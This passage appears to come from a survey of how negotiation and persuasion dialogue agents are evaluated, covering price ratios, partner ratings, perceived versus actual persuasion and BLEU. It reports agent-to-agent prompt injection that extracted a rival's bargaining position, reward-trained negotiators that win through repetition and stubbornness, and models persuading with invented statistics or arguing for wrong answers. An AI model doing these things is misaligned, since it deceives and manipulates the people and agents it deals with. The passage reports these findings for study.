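Something like this probably happened to HED+RNN in Joshi and colleagues' study, where its average ratio was −3.68. The lowest possible ratio, from giving the item away, is −2.33 when the buyer's target is 70% of the listed price and −1 when it is 50%. If the study used the dataset's usual targets, an average of −3.68 must come largely from sales at very low prices to buyers whose target was 90%. Researchers who use this ratio should also report the median. They should report the agreement rate too, because failed negotiations have no price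 and are left out of the average.

### When the rater is the opponent

A tourist and the clerk who books a table for them want the same thing, so the tourist's opinion is a reasonable guide to the clerk's performance. A buyer's opinion of a seller is harder to interpret. If the seller gets 38.40 for the kit instead of 30, the buyer is 8.40 worse off. A low rating could mean that the seller bargained badly, or that it bargained well and the buyer resents the price.

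It helps to separate three questions. The agent's own score or the sale price ratio shows whether it won. The joint score and Pareto optimality show whether the deal was good for both sides. Only the partner can tell us whether they would deal with the agent again, so for this question it is no problem that the rater is also the opponent.

Negotiation psychologists measure the partner's view with a questionnaire called the Subjective Value Inventory (SVI), which Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) developed in *What do people value when they negotiate?* They define subjective value as the social and emotional consequences of a negotiation. They first asked 103 people, including students, members of the public and professional negotiators, what they had valued in their own negotiations. Experts then sorted the 20 categories of answers into four groups: feelings about the outcome, about oneself,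 about the process and about the relationship.

Curhan and colleagues give three reasons to measure these feelings. People value being treated with respect for its own sake. They also have to judge their own success by intuition, because they almost never learn the best deal the other side would have accepted. And good feelings may lead to better deals later.

*The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) provides some evidence for the last point. People negotiated twice, and those with higher subjective value after the first round did better in the second, even after allowing for their first-round results. Subjective value also predicted whether they wanted to negotiate with the same person again, while their objective results did not.

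The *Subjective Value Inventory* (SVI; Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2005) isn't independent of the price, though. Its first question is about how satisfied people are with their own outcome, and a buyer who got the kit for 30 dollars has good reason to give a high rating. Researchers who want to know how a bot treated people should therefore report the scores for the four groups of questions separately.

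### HED and HED+RNN

In both studies of Craigslist sellers, buyers rated HED+RNN more persuasive than HED, but HED sold at higher prices. In Zhou and colleagues' study, HED+RNN scored 2.3 for persuasiveness and HED scored 1.8, while their prices were 0.49 and 0.62. In Joshi and colleagues' study, the ratings were 2.81 for HED+RNN and 2.50 for HED, and the prices were −3.68 and −2.13.

Buyers may have rated HED+RNN generously because it conceded too much and gave them the better price. There could also be a halo effect, since Zhou and colleagues' buyers rated it higher on coherence and naturalness too.

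Chance is another possible explanation, especially in the second study, where only two people may have rated HED and one cheap sale can change the average price a lot. The first study's evidence is stronger, because the difference of 0.5 in persuasiveness is about two standard errors, using the earlier estimate of about 0.23. Zhou and colleagues don't give the spread of the prices, so we can't tell how many standard errors the price difference of 0.13 represents.

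Across all five systems in each study, higher ratings tended to go with higher prices. The correlation between persuasiveness and price is 0.51 for Zhou and colleagues' buyers and 0.83 for Joshi and colleagues'. It is 0.88 for Zhou and colleagues' readers, who had no money at stake even in the role-play. Those readers also ranked HED and HED+RNN in the same order as their prices. We would expect this if being the opponent distorts the ratings, but five systems are too few to establish it.

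### Agents that win by repeating themselves

An agent can also improve its score at the expense of its language. When Lewis and colleagues let both practice partners change during training, the partners' messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers kept one partner fixed and regularly retrained the other on human dialogues. This mostly worked, but their strongest agent often began messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. The agent had probably learned that such phrases usually come just before the end of a negotiation.

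He and colleagues found a more extreme case. They trained some agents to choose each word and others to choose only a dialogue act and a price, for which a separate component retrieved a suitable sentence from human dialogues. Workers chatted with an agent or another person, then rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had "demonstrated reasonable human behavior". The first three columns of figures below come from He and colleagues. The last two show the average utility recalculated to include failed negotiations.

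| Negotiator on CraigslistBargain | Human-likeness | Utility | Agreement rate | Utility, failure = 0 | Utility, failure = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Imitates words | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | −0.24 | −0.49 |
| Imitates acts | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Imitates acts, with rules for prices | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Words, rewarded for utility | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | 0.31 | −0.38 |
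| Acts, rewarded for utility | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | 0.22 | −0.56 |

The word-based agent with a reward for utility averaged a perfect utility score of 1.00, but people rated its human-likeness at only 1.7. Three sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote. When buying, it almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price.

The perfect score almost certainly leaves out the 69% of negotiations that failed. If a failure counts as 0, the same as a sale at the midpoint, this agent still comes first. If it counts as −1, the value He and colleagues used in training, the agent that imitates dialogue acts and follows rules for prices comes first, and the stubborn agents do worse than people.

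Repetitive language can't be the whole reason for the low ratings. The act-based agents all took their sentences from human dialogues, but training with the utility reward still lowered their human-likeness rating from 3.3 to 2.8. The agent trained with that reward had learned to insist on its offer and never compromise, which annoyed people. The human-likeness question was about reasonable behaviour, so an annoyed buyer could fairly answer no even if every sentence was perfect.

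### Happier with the same payoff

Partners' opinions can also change when their payoff does not. In *Towards Automated Negotiation Agents that use Chat Interface* (2013), Zuckerman, Segal-Halevi and colleagues had 32 students negotiate a job offer with an automated employer. Half chose their offers from menus, and half typed freely while a hidden person translated their messages for the program. Each student's course bonus depended on their result.

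The students scored about the same with menus (398 points) as with chat (385), but those who chatted were happier with the result (3.95 out of 5, against 3.1) and thought it fairer (4 against 3.26). The employer scored lower in chat, with 438 points against 484 with menus. It had no good way to handle offers on single issues, which people made much more often in chat.

In a second experiment, with 24 people, the program refused to discuss such partial offers. The difference in happiness almost disappeared (3.3 against 3.4), and the difference in fairness was no longer significant. People may have enjoyed settling one issue at a time, or the first result may have been partly luck. Zuckerman and colleagues also report seven students in each group of the first experiment as 35%, which would be right for groups of 20 but not of 16.

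Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, returned to the books, hats and balls. They trained six agents, half of them with a selfish reward (the agent's own points) and half with a fair one. The fair reward subtracts three quarters of the difference between the two players' scores, so an 8–4 deal is worth only 5 to the agent that gets 8. The agents also practised with different partners. About 100 people then negotiated with each agent. Three of the agents show the pattern:

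| Reward, and practice partner | Agent's points (all / deals only) | Person's points (all) | No deal | Satisfaction | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, with an imitator | 5.58 / 6.96 | 4.70 | 20% | 3.63 | 2.93 |
| Selfish, with a selfish agent | 5.90 / 6.54 | 6.18 | 10% | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| Fair, with an imitator | 5.99 / 6.32 | 5.72 | 5% | 4.24 | 3.87 |

The first agent, trained in the standard way, scored the most points on the deals it made but the fewest overall of these three. The second had trained against an opponent that wouldn't give in, and had apparently learned that neither side scores when both are stubborn. It had the highest joint score of all six agents.

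Chawla and colleagues suggest that people were more satisfied with the fair agents because they earned more points from them. That can't explain the ratings of the second agent, which was best for both sides. People earned more from it than from any of the fair agents, but they were less satisfied and liked it less. They may have been reacting to how it bargained, although Chawla and colleagues don't test this particular difference.

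### Deals and opinions with language models

Language models write fluently enough that the collapse into three repeated sentences is no longer the main worry, but they still leave a lot of value unclaimed. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 buying and selling tasks. Claude came close to the Pareto frontier in only 21.2% of them, and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Both models reached deals that were close to the frontier and also reasonably even in between 8% and 9% of tasks.

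People also leave value unclaimed. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, a language model then interviewed each side confidentially and proposed a revised deal. Participants adopted the proposal 87% of the time and rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than people without this help. Some of that increase may come from being interviewed rather than from the better terms.

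*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to measure both deals and partner opinion. In its competition, 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the agents held about 120,000 negotiations with one another. The researchers recorded how much value each agent claimed, how much the two sides created together, how many turns they took, and the subjective value that the other agent reported.

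Agents instructed to be warmer left their partners with higher subjective value and closed more deals. When there were several issues to trade, they also earned more points overall. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more, so a table of earnings from completed deals alone would have favoured the dominant agents. Lewis and colleagues' agents faced the same trade-off.

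The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, planting commands in its messages to make the other agent reveal its bargaining position. It ranked in the bottom 4% for subjective value. But an agent can claim a lot of value and still leave its partner satisfied. The agent with the best combined result, which prepared carefully before negotiating, was in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, the 99th for value created and the 97th for subjective value.

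These opinions came from other language models, which have no stake in the outcome. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate with the agents, and people's and agents' subjective value correlated moderately, at 0.54. The people completed 1,550 negotiations, or about six per agent if spread evenly, but the researchers estimated that a reliable ranking would take at least 100 per agent.

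People may also fail to notice a worse deal when an agent negotiates for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees in four parallel versions of the same market. Some agents ran on Opus 4.5 and others on the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12.

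The employees' fairness ratings were almost identical, averaging 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so an average near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. The employees then saw the results of all four markets and ranked them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

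## Rated persuasiveness and actual change of mind

A negotiation over a tyre kit ends with a price, but the transcript of a conversation about a charity or an election may not show whether it worked. Persuasion succeeds if the conversation changes what the other person believes, intends or does. Measuring this takes time and many participants, so researchers often ask people how persuasive the agent was instead. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of how language models persuade, notes that much earlier research is about people's perceptions. In one experiment it describes, people often found vaccination messages written by AI more persuasive than messages by human authors, unless a label said that an AI had written them. These ratings don't show which messages made anyone more willing to get vaccinated.

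### What people mean by "persuasive"

Someone who calls a message persuasive may be judging the argument, predicting its effect on other people or reporting a change in their own view. Questionnaires often mix these judgements. *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, an experiment on messages about exercise, adds up three ratings, each from 0 to 3: whether the material was convincing, whether it would make inactive people of the participant's age more active, and whether it would help to convince the participant's friends and family. Someone who found it completely unconvincing but was sure it would work on everyone else would score 6 out of 9. *Tailored Cigarette Warning Messages* measures only the rater's own reaction, with statements such as "This message discourages me from wanting to smoke". This is clearer, but a smoker who had already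 decided to quit could strongly agree without having changed their mind.

Some online forums offer a more direct measure, because people who post an opinion there also say whether a reply changed their view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) compared such statements with the judgements of language models and found only slight agreement (Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.18). The posters' statements are still self-reports, and people who invite others to challenge their opinions may be unusually willing to change them.

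People also tend to think that others are more easily influenced than they are themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in 1983. It is a particular problem when raters only read a transcript, because they have to judge the effect on someone else.

Two studies of health messages suggest that ratings of persuasiveness depend on whom the rater has in mind. In *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness* (2016), 195 people rated messages that recommended screening for colorectal cancer. They rated the messages as least effective for themselves, more effective for people over 50, and most effective for people in general. According to *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2008), which tested 155 students and 100 members of the public, most people think of more than one person or group when they rate a message. The more people or groups they think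 of, the higher they rate it.

This may be one reason Zhou and colleagues' readers found every seller more persuasive than the buyers did. But Cho and colleagues' observers thought the moderator bots had influenced participants less than the participants themselves reported, so if the observers were wrong, they underestimated the influence. They were judging the effect on one particular person whose replies they could read, which gave them less need to rely on assumptions about how gullible people are.

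### Forty correlations and 151 pairs

Researchers in health communication have argued for nearly twenty years about whether ratings predict persuasion. It matters to them because campaign planners routinely show draft advertisements to a sample of people and use the ones rated highest. The researchers call these ratings perceived message effectiveness. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* defines actual message effectiveness as a message's ability to produce the intended effects on attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

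Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of messages and their attitudes. They corrected this figure for measurement error, so the correlations in the original data were lower. They concluded that ratings are valuable when planners can't easily measure actual effects.

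People might also rate a message highly because it has already persuaded them. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007) reports five studies, each with 119 to 237 participants, and all five better fitted the opposite explanation, that finding a message effective leads to persuasion. Seth Noar and colleagues later reviewed six studies that followed people who had seen anti-tobacco messages. People's ratings of the messages correlated at 0.26 with their later intentions to quit and at 0.20 with their later quitting behavior.

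In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe examined whether the higher-rated of two messages persuades people more, which is closer to what a campaign planner needs to know. In 151 comparisons, the higher-rated message did so 58% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

With 151 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 66%. Even at 66%, a planner who trusted the ratings would choose the weaker message about a third of the time.

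Advertising research gives a similar figure. According to *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles*, copy testing (trying out advertisements on consumers) identified the better of two advertisements 59% of the time, and experts did so 55% of the time. The better advertisement was the one more people remembered the next day, so this isn't strictly a test of persuasion.

### How both findings can be true

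O'Keefe argued in 2019 that a correlation of 0.41 is consistent with a success rate close to chance, because the correlation compares people and the success rate compares messages. He illustrated this with invented data for three messages, each with four readers. The data include each reader's rating of the message and a score for how much it persuaded them.

| Message | Four readers (rating, persuasion) | Average rating | Average persuasion |
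|---|---|---|---|
| A | (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78) | 67 | 63 |
| B | (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80) | 65 | 65 |
| C | (78, 82), (68, 72), (58, 62), (48, 52) | 63 | 67 |

The correlation between rating and persuasion is 0.96 across the 12 readers, since those who gave higher ratings were nearly always persuaded more. However, the correlation is −1.00 across the three messages. A planner who chose the message with the highest average rating would pick message A, which persuades least.

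This can happen because readers of the same message differ by as much as 30 points, while the messages' averages differ by only 4. The correlation across individuals therefore comes almost entirely from differences between people.

O'Keefe suggests that ratings may reflect how ready someone already is to change. A smoker who has set a date for quitting finds anti-smoking advertisements convincing and then quits, while a committed smoker dismisses them and keeps smoking. The ratings would predict who quits even if the advertisements had no effect. There is some evidence for this, since people who had already received the HPV vaccine rated messages promoting it more favourably than people who hadn't.

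The same mistake is easy to make with dialogue agents. Suppose 200 people talk to a charity bot, and those who rate it as more persuasive also give more. This may be because generous people like charity bots, so we can't conclude that a bot with an average rating of 3.8 would raise more money than one with 3.4. For that conclusion, we need the system-level correlation between ratings and donations, which is measured across bots rather than across people.

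*Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, a later article on the same mistake, says that the two correlations can differ but don't have to. It gives the example of a fundraising study in which people who felt more shame also had stronger intentions to donate. But when the researcher compared appeals designed to arouse shame, arousing it was not associated with those intentions.

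O'Keefe also calculated the correlation between ratings and effects across messages in 35 studies. The average was −0.05, or practically zero.

### Replies to O'Keefe

Several researchers published replies to the 2018 review. Joseph Cappella defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Noar and colleagues objected that the studies in the review measured perceived effectiveness in very different ways and used different designs. Davis and Duke pointed to public health campaigns that had worked in practice.

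Noar and colleagues' objection is reasonable, since asking people about their own wish to smoke may predict persuasion better than asking what would convince their friends. The success of real campaigns is weaker evidence, because a campaign can work even if its planners would have done just as well by choosing at random among several decent advertisements.

The 58% should also be read with caution because, when two messages are about equally good, no rating can reliably predict which will do better, and chance will often decide which comes out ahead in the experiment. Most experiments on message design find only small differences between versions. Ratings would probably do better at telling a broken bot from a working one, but that doesn't much help someone choosing between two good language models.

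The best-known newer evidence in favour of ratings comes from Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. They randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch anti-vaping advertisements or control videos, and followed them for three weeks. The advertisements got higher ratings than the control videos and made the adolescents less susceptible to vaping. Ratings from the first visit predicted susceptibility at every later visit. Ratings of the likely effect on behaviour did better than ratings of the message itself, because they statistically accounted for the whole effect of the advertisements on susceptibility.

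*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) cites this trial as evidence against the critics. But the trial compared anti-vaping advertisements with control videos. It shows that ratings can distinguish an anti-vaping message from a control video, but not whether they can help a planner choose between several anti-vaping messages.

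Carrella and colleagues needed this argument because they measured only ratings. In three studies, people found political advertisements more persuasive when the text suited their personality, and a pop-up warning about targeting made no meaningful difference. They add that their scale included intentions, such as "I would click on this link after seeing the ad". But someone can intend to click on a link without changing their vote, so the warning may have affected persuasion without affecting the ratings, or the targeting may never have changed anyone's politics.

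### Debates with a formal winner

Most studies of dialogue agents have too few agents to calculate a useful system-level correlation. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* ranks 22 debaters in two ways, but neither ranking measures actual persuasion. Thirteen debaters were computer science students, and the other nine were versions of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, which newer models have since surpassed. They held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, and the researchers told each debater whether to argue from the left or the right.

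The debates took place on a platform called PERSUASIO, which applies a formal theory of argument. It classifies each sentence as a move, such as making a claim, asking why, giving a reason or conceding. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. If no one has lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw.

For the other ranking, crowd workers read pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgements. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn both these judgements and the formal results into rankings.

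The crowd workers ranked all nine language models above all 13 students. In the formal ranking, a student came first, and students took five of the top ten places. (The paper's text gives six, but its table lists five.) Robinson and colleagues conclude that there is a systematic gap between rhetorical fluency and argument strength.

All nine models are in the top 14 of the published formal ranking, with an average rank of 8, compared with about 14 for the students. The models therefore did better on average by both measures, although their lead was much smaller under the formal rules.

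The two rankings put 62% of all pairs of debaters in the same order, but that agreement comes mainly from pairs of a model and a student. They agree on exactly 50% of pairs of students and 39% of pairs of models. The crowd workers' opinions therefore did not help predict which of two students, or which of two models, would do better under the rules. The numbers of debaters are small, and Robinson and colleagues did no significance tests, so the pattern could partly be chance.

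The formal ranking also has problems. Each model judged whether it had lost, so a model could rank high by never conceding. The basic version of Mistral Medium ranked second without ever debating a student.

A debater can also win by these rules without changing anyone's mind. The debaters defended assigned positions, so someone who conceded may never have believed the claim. A politician can lose a formal debate and still persuade the audience. Robinson and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

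### Measuring a change of mind

To measure actual persuasion, researchers need to know what people would have thought without the persuader. They first ask participants how much they agree with a statement, for example on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to talk with either the persuader or, as a control, a partner who discusses something unrelated for about the same length of time. Afterwards, everyone answers the original question again.

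Suppose the persuader's partners move from an average of 50 to 60, while the control group moves from 50 to 53. The persuader's effect is

(60 − 50) − (53 − 50) = 7 points

The 3-point change in the control group might come from answering the same question twice or from having a pleasant chat. Random assignment matters because it makes the two groups similar at the start, including in their readiness to change their minds. Researchers should also report how many people left early, because the most stubborn participants may be the first to quit.

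In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used this design with GPT-5 as the persuader. GPT-5 argued for the statement if a person's initial agreement was 50 or less, and against it otherwise. A participant in the control group might rate the statement "Social media are making people stupid" but discuss whether dogs are better than cats.

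A control group is especially important here because the persuader always pushes people away from their starting side. People's answers vary a little each time, and someone who gives an unusually high answer will probably give a lower one next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them. Without a control group, this regression to the mean would look like persuasion.

GPT-5 shifted people's views significantly more than the control conversations did on standard debating topics (32 people), on personal decisions such as whether to leave a job (106 people) and in spoken conversations (24 people). The comparison included 171 people in total, which seems to leave only nine in the control group, so the size of GPT-5's effect is quite uncertain.

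Moore and colleagues also asked people for their opinion after each of the persuader's messages. Of the 84 people whose answers they grouped, 44 barely changed their opinion. The other 40 changed theirs about eleven times as much on average, mostly early on, and then moved partway back. An average effect of 7 points could therefore mean that everyone moved a little, or that half moved 14 points and the rest didn't move at all.

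Opinions can also drift back after the experiment, so researchers should ask the question again weeks later. They need to ask the control group too, because an election campaign or a news story can change everyone's opinion in the meantime.

The main disadvantage of this method is that it needs many participants. Suppose individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between a persuader and a control conversation, researchers would need about 63 people in each group. To detect a 3-point difference between two persuaders, they would need about 700 in each group. Asking 50 people for ratings is much cheaper, which helps to explain why so many studies do it.

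### Experiments with language models

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers work up to October 2025, describes several such experiments. In one by Hackenburg and colleagues, a single message from a language model moved people's attitudes to a policy by about 6 percentage points compared with a control group. In preregistered experiments by Lin and colleagues in three countries, a three-round dialogue changed people's preferences between candidates and their support for policies, and part of the effect remained more than a month later.

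Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human opponents in live debates on social and political topics. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, and more persuasive when it had some personal information about the participant. Carrella and colleagues report that GPT-4 with this information increased the odds of a change of opinion by 81.7% compared with a human opponent.

An increase in odds is easy to misread as an increase in probability. If 40% of people would change their opinion after debating a person, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising those odds by 81.7% gives 1.21, which is a probability of about 55%. The comparison shows only which opponent was more persuasive. Measuring how much either one changed people's opinions requires a control conversation.

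In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people, 888 of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either one of the other 354 participants or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money for succeeding.

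Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. But these figures include answers that people would have chosen anyway. The effect is clearer from the share of questions they got right:

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
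| None (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

People chose the wrong answer about 45% of the time when Claude argued for it, and about 30% of the time when they worked alone. Claude's effect was therefore about 15 percentage points, twice that of the human persuaders. The control group had no conversation, so the design can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of having someone to talk to. This matters less for comparing Claude with the human persuaders, since participants had a partner in both cases.

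Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point per question, mostly because people became harder to mislead. A test with a single question would have made Claude look considerably more persuasive than it was over a longer conversation. In a second study, people followed advice from another model, DeepSeek v3, no more often overall than advice from the earlier human persuaders, but they followed its wrong advice more often.

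Liu and colleagues also found that Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for people, and more often used words that express complete certainty, such as "totally". People who saw more of these words were more likely to follow the advice. Sounding certain may therefore affect both ratings and behaviour, which would be one reason to expect the two to agree. This part of the evidence is only correlational, and such words may simply accompany other features of Claude's style.

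*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found large differences between studies, and too little evidence to say whether language models are more or less persuasive than people overall. One reason for the differences may be that persuasion depends on what people believe about the persuader. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs. When people had first read a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased towards the other political party, it changed their beliefs 28% less than in a neutral control group, even though the researchers had told the model to stay truthful in every case. A single experiment therefore can't establish how persuasive an agent is in general.

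An agent can also have a large effect by arguing dishonestly. In an experiment that Noels and colleagues describe, models told to invent plausible statistics changed people's positions more successfully in personalized debates than ordinary human arguments did.

### Demand effects and real donations

Even a randomized experiment can overestimate persuasion if participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Someone who hears several arguments against social media and is then asked the same question about it again can easily tell which way their answer is supposed to move. They may also change their answer out of politeness.

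A control conversation about dogs and cats doesn't remove demand effects, because it doesn't suggest an answer to the question about social media. Asking for an opinion after every message, as Moore and colleagues did, gives more detail but probably makes the purpose of the study more obvious. Researchers can partly hide the purpose by asking about several other issues, or by repeating the question weeks later in what looks like a separate survey. Demand effects are less of a problem when comparing two persuaders who argue for the same thing, since participants can guess the desired answer equally well in both groups.

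Another solution is to give participants a financial stake in their answers. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers lost money if they followed bad advice, so few would have followed it just to be polite. Political opinions have no correct answer to reward, but researchers can ask people who say that a charity deserves support to give it some of their own money.

Persuasion for Good measured real donations, and 54% of the persuadees donated. But it had no control group, so we don't know how many would have donated after a conversation about something else. If 45% would have, the persuaders added only 9 donors per 100 people.

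A better experiment would randomly assign people to one of several bots or to a control conversation, give everyone the same bonus, and let them decide in private how much to donate. Researchers should compare the average donation across everyone, including people who gave nothing. If they counted only the donors, a bot that persuaded many reluctant people to give 5 cents each would seem worse than one that persuaded only people who were already generous.

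Donations are an imperfect measure too, because someone might give out of guilt or to look kind without thinking any better of the charity. That difference should matter to a researcher studying changes of opinion, even if it may not matter to a fundraiser. The sums in these experiments are also small, and a bot that can persuade people to give a few cents may not be able to persuade them to set up a monthly payment.

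Researchers who only want to know which of two agents is more persuasive may not need to measure donations every time. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares results from 317 studies of 22 message variations, and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This supports measuring changes in attitude instead of behaviour, but not relying on ratings of persuasiveness, because a person can rate a message highly without changing their attitude.

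## How BLEU scores a reply, and why one reference is not enough

BLEU doesn't require a rater or a buyer, so researchers can recalculate it after every change to a system. Both papers on the Craigslist sellers report it, although Zhou and colleagues write that "in dialog modeling it is not a reliable metric".

### From translation to conversation

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy") in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. They wanted to help developers quickly "weed out bad ideas from good ideas" (quoted in Reiter, *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, 2018). Comparing words makes sense for translation because the original sentence fixes what a translator has to say. Two good translations will usually share many words, so a machine translation that shares many words with a translator's version is probably good too. Papineni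 and colleagues also designed the score for several reference translations of each sentence.

Dialogue researchers borrowed BLEU from machine translation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) describes how Alan Ritter and colleagues built a chatbot in 2011 by treating a Twitter message as a sentence to translate and the reply as its translation. They generated replies with translation software and scored them with BLEU, and others followed. But a recorded conversation contains only one reply to each message, so most dialogue researchers had only one reference reply to score against.

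### The formula

A program first splits both texts into tokens, which here are words, prices and punctuation marks. It then counts how many of the reply's token sequences also occur in the reference. It does this separately for single tokens, pairs, triples and sequences of four (n-grams, where n is the length). The precision for each length is

pₙ = matching sequences of n tokens / all sequences of n tokens in the reply

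BLEU "clips" the matches, which means it counts a sequence at most as often as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "go" twice, the reply "go go go go" gets 2/4 for single tokens instead of 4/4. Without clipping, a system could get perfect precision for single tokens by repeating one common word.

The usual version, BLEU-4, combines the four precisions in a geometric mean and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

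BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if the reply is longer than the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the number of tokens in the reply and r is the number in the reference. BLEU needs the penalty because precision alone favours very short replies, which have few tokens that could fail to match the reference. BLEU-2 is the same calculation using only single tokens and pairs.

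### Four answers to an offer of 30 dollars

In the tyre-kit conversation, the buyer asks to pay 30 dollars for a kit listed at 40. Suppose the recorded seller had answered, "I can't go that low. I could go down to 38.4." This line actually comes from FeHED, whereas a real reference would come from a human seller. It has 13 tokens, counting "can't" and "38.4" as one each and including both full stops. The table shows how four possible replies score against it.

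| Reply | Single tokens | Pairs | Triples | Fours | Brevity penalty | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can't go that low. I could go down to 30. | 12/13 | 10/12 | 9/11 | 8/10 | 1 | 0.84 |
| I could go down to 38.4. | 7/7 | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| How about 37.6? I will deliver to you. | 3/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0.74 | 0 |
| I can do that. | 3/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0.20 | 0 |

The top reply differs from the reference only in the price. This costs it one single token and two sequences of each other length, so BLEU-4 is

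(12/13 × 10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10)^(1/4) = (72/143)^(1/4) ≈ 0.84

Yet this seller has given the buyer everything they asked for. The reply also contradicts itself by refusing 30 dollars and then offering it. "I could go down to 38.4" makes the same offer as the reference but gets half the score because it is shorter.

The offer of 37.6 with delivery is FeHED's reply in the other published version of this conversation. It is a reasonable counter-offer, but it shares only "I", "to" and the full stop with the reference. None of its pairs match, so the geometric mean is 0. HED's actual reply, "I can do that", also gets 0, so with this reference BLEU gives a reasonable counter-offer the same score as giving in completely.

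Many programs avoid such zeros by smoothing, which gives sequences a little credit even when nothing matches. If we add 1 to both the matches and the totals for all sequences longer than one token, the counter-offer gets about 0.11 and "I can do that" about 0.06. Both scores are still far below the garbled concession's 0.84.

Joshi and colleagues replaced every price with a placeholder that gives it as a share of the listed price, so 35 dollars for a 40-dollar kit becomes 0.875. This helps a model learn from items with very different prices, but it wouldn't fix the problem in the example. The reference would contain 0.96 and the reply 0.75, so the reply would still have only one wrong token out of 13.

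Small technical choices also change the score. If the program removes the punctuation first, the top reply gets 0.89 instead of 0.84, so deleting two full stops adds about 5 points on the 0 to 100 scale that most papers use. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, a 2021 study of evaluation on the MultiWOZ dataset of tourists and clerks, builds on earlier work that found inconsistencies between implementations of BLEU. It also describes automatic scores of this kind as the standard way to evaluate neural dialogue systems at the time, so the problem affected a lot of research.

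To score a whole system, the program normally adds up the matches and totals over all replies before it divides, so a zero precision in one reply doesn't by itself make the whole system's score zero. If a test contained only the garbled concession and the counter-offer, the pooled precision for pairs would be 10/21 and the system's BLEU-4 would be about 0.45.

### The argument against a single reference

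The example shows that BLEU can go badly wrong, but not that it usually does. The general argument has three premises:

1. At most points in a conversation, many different replies would be valid.
2. With one reference, a reply gets credit only for the token sequences that it shares with the recorded reply.
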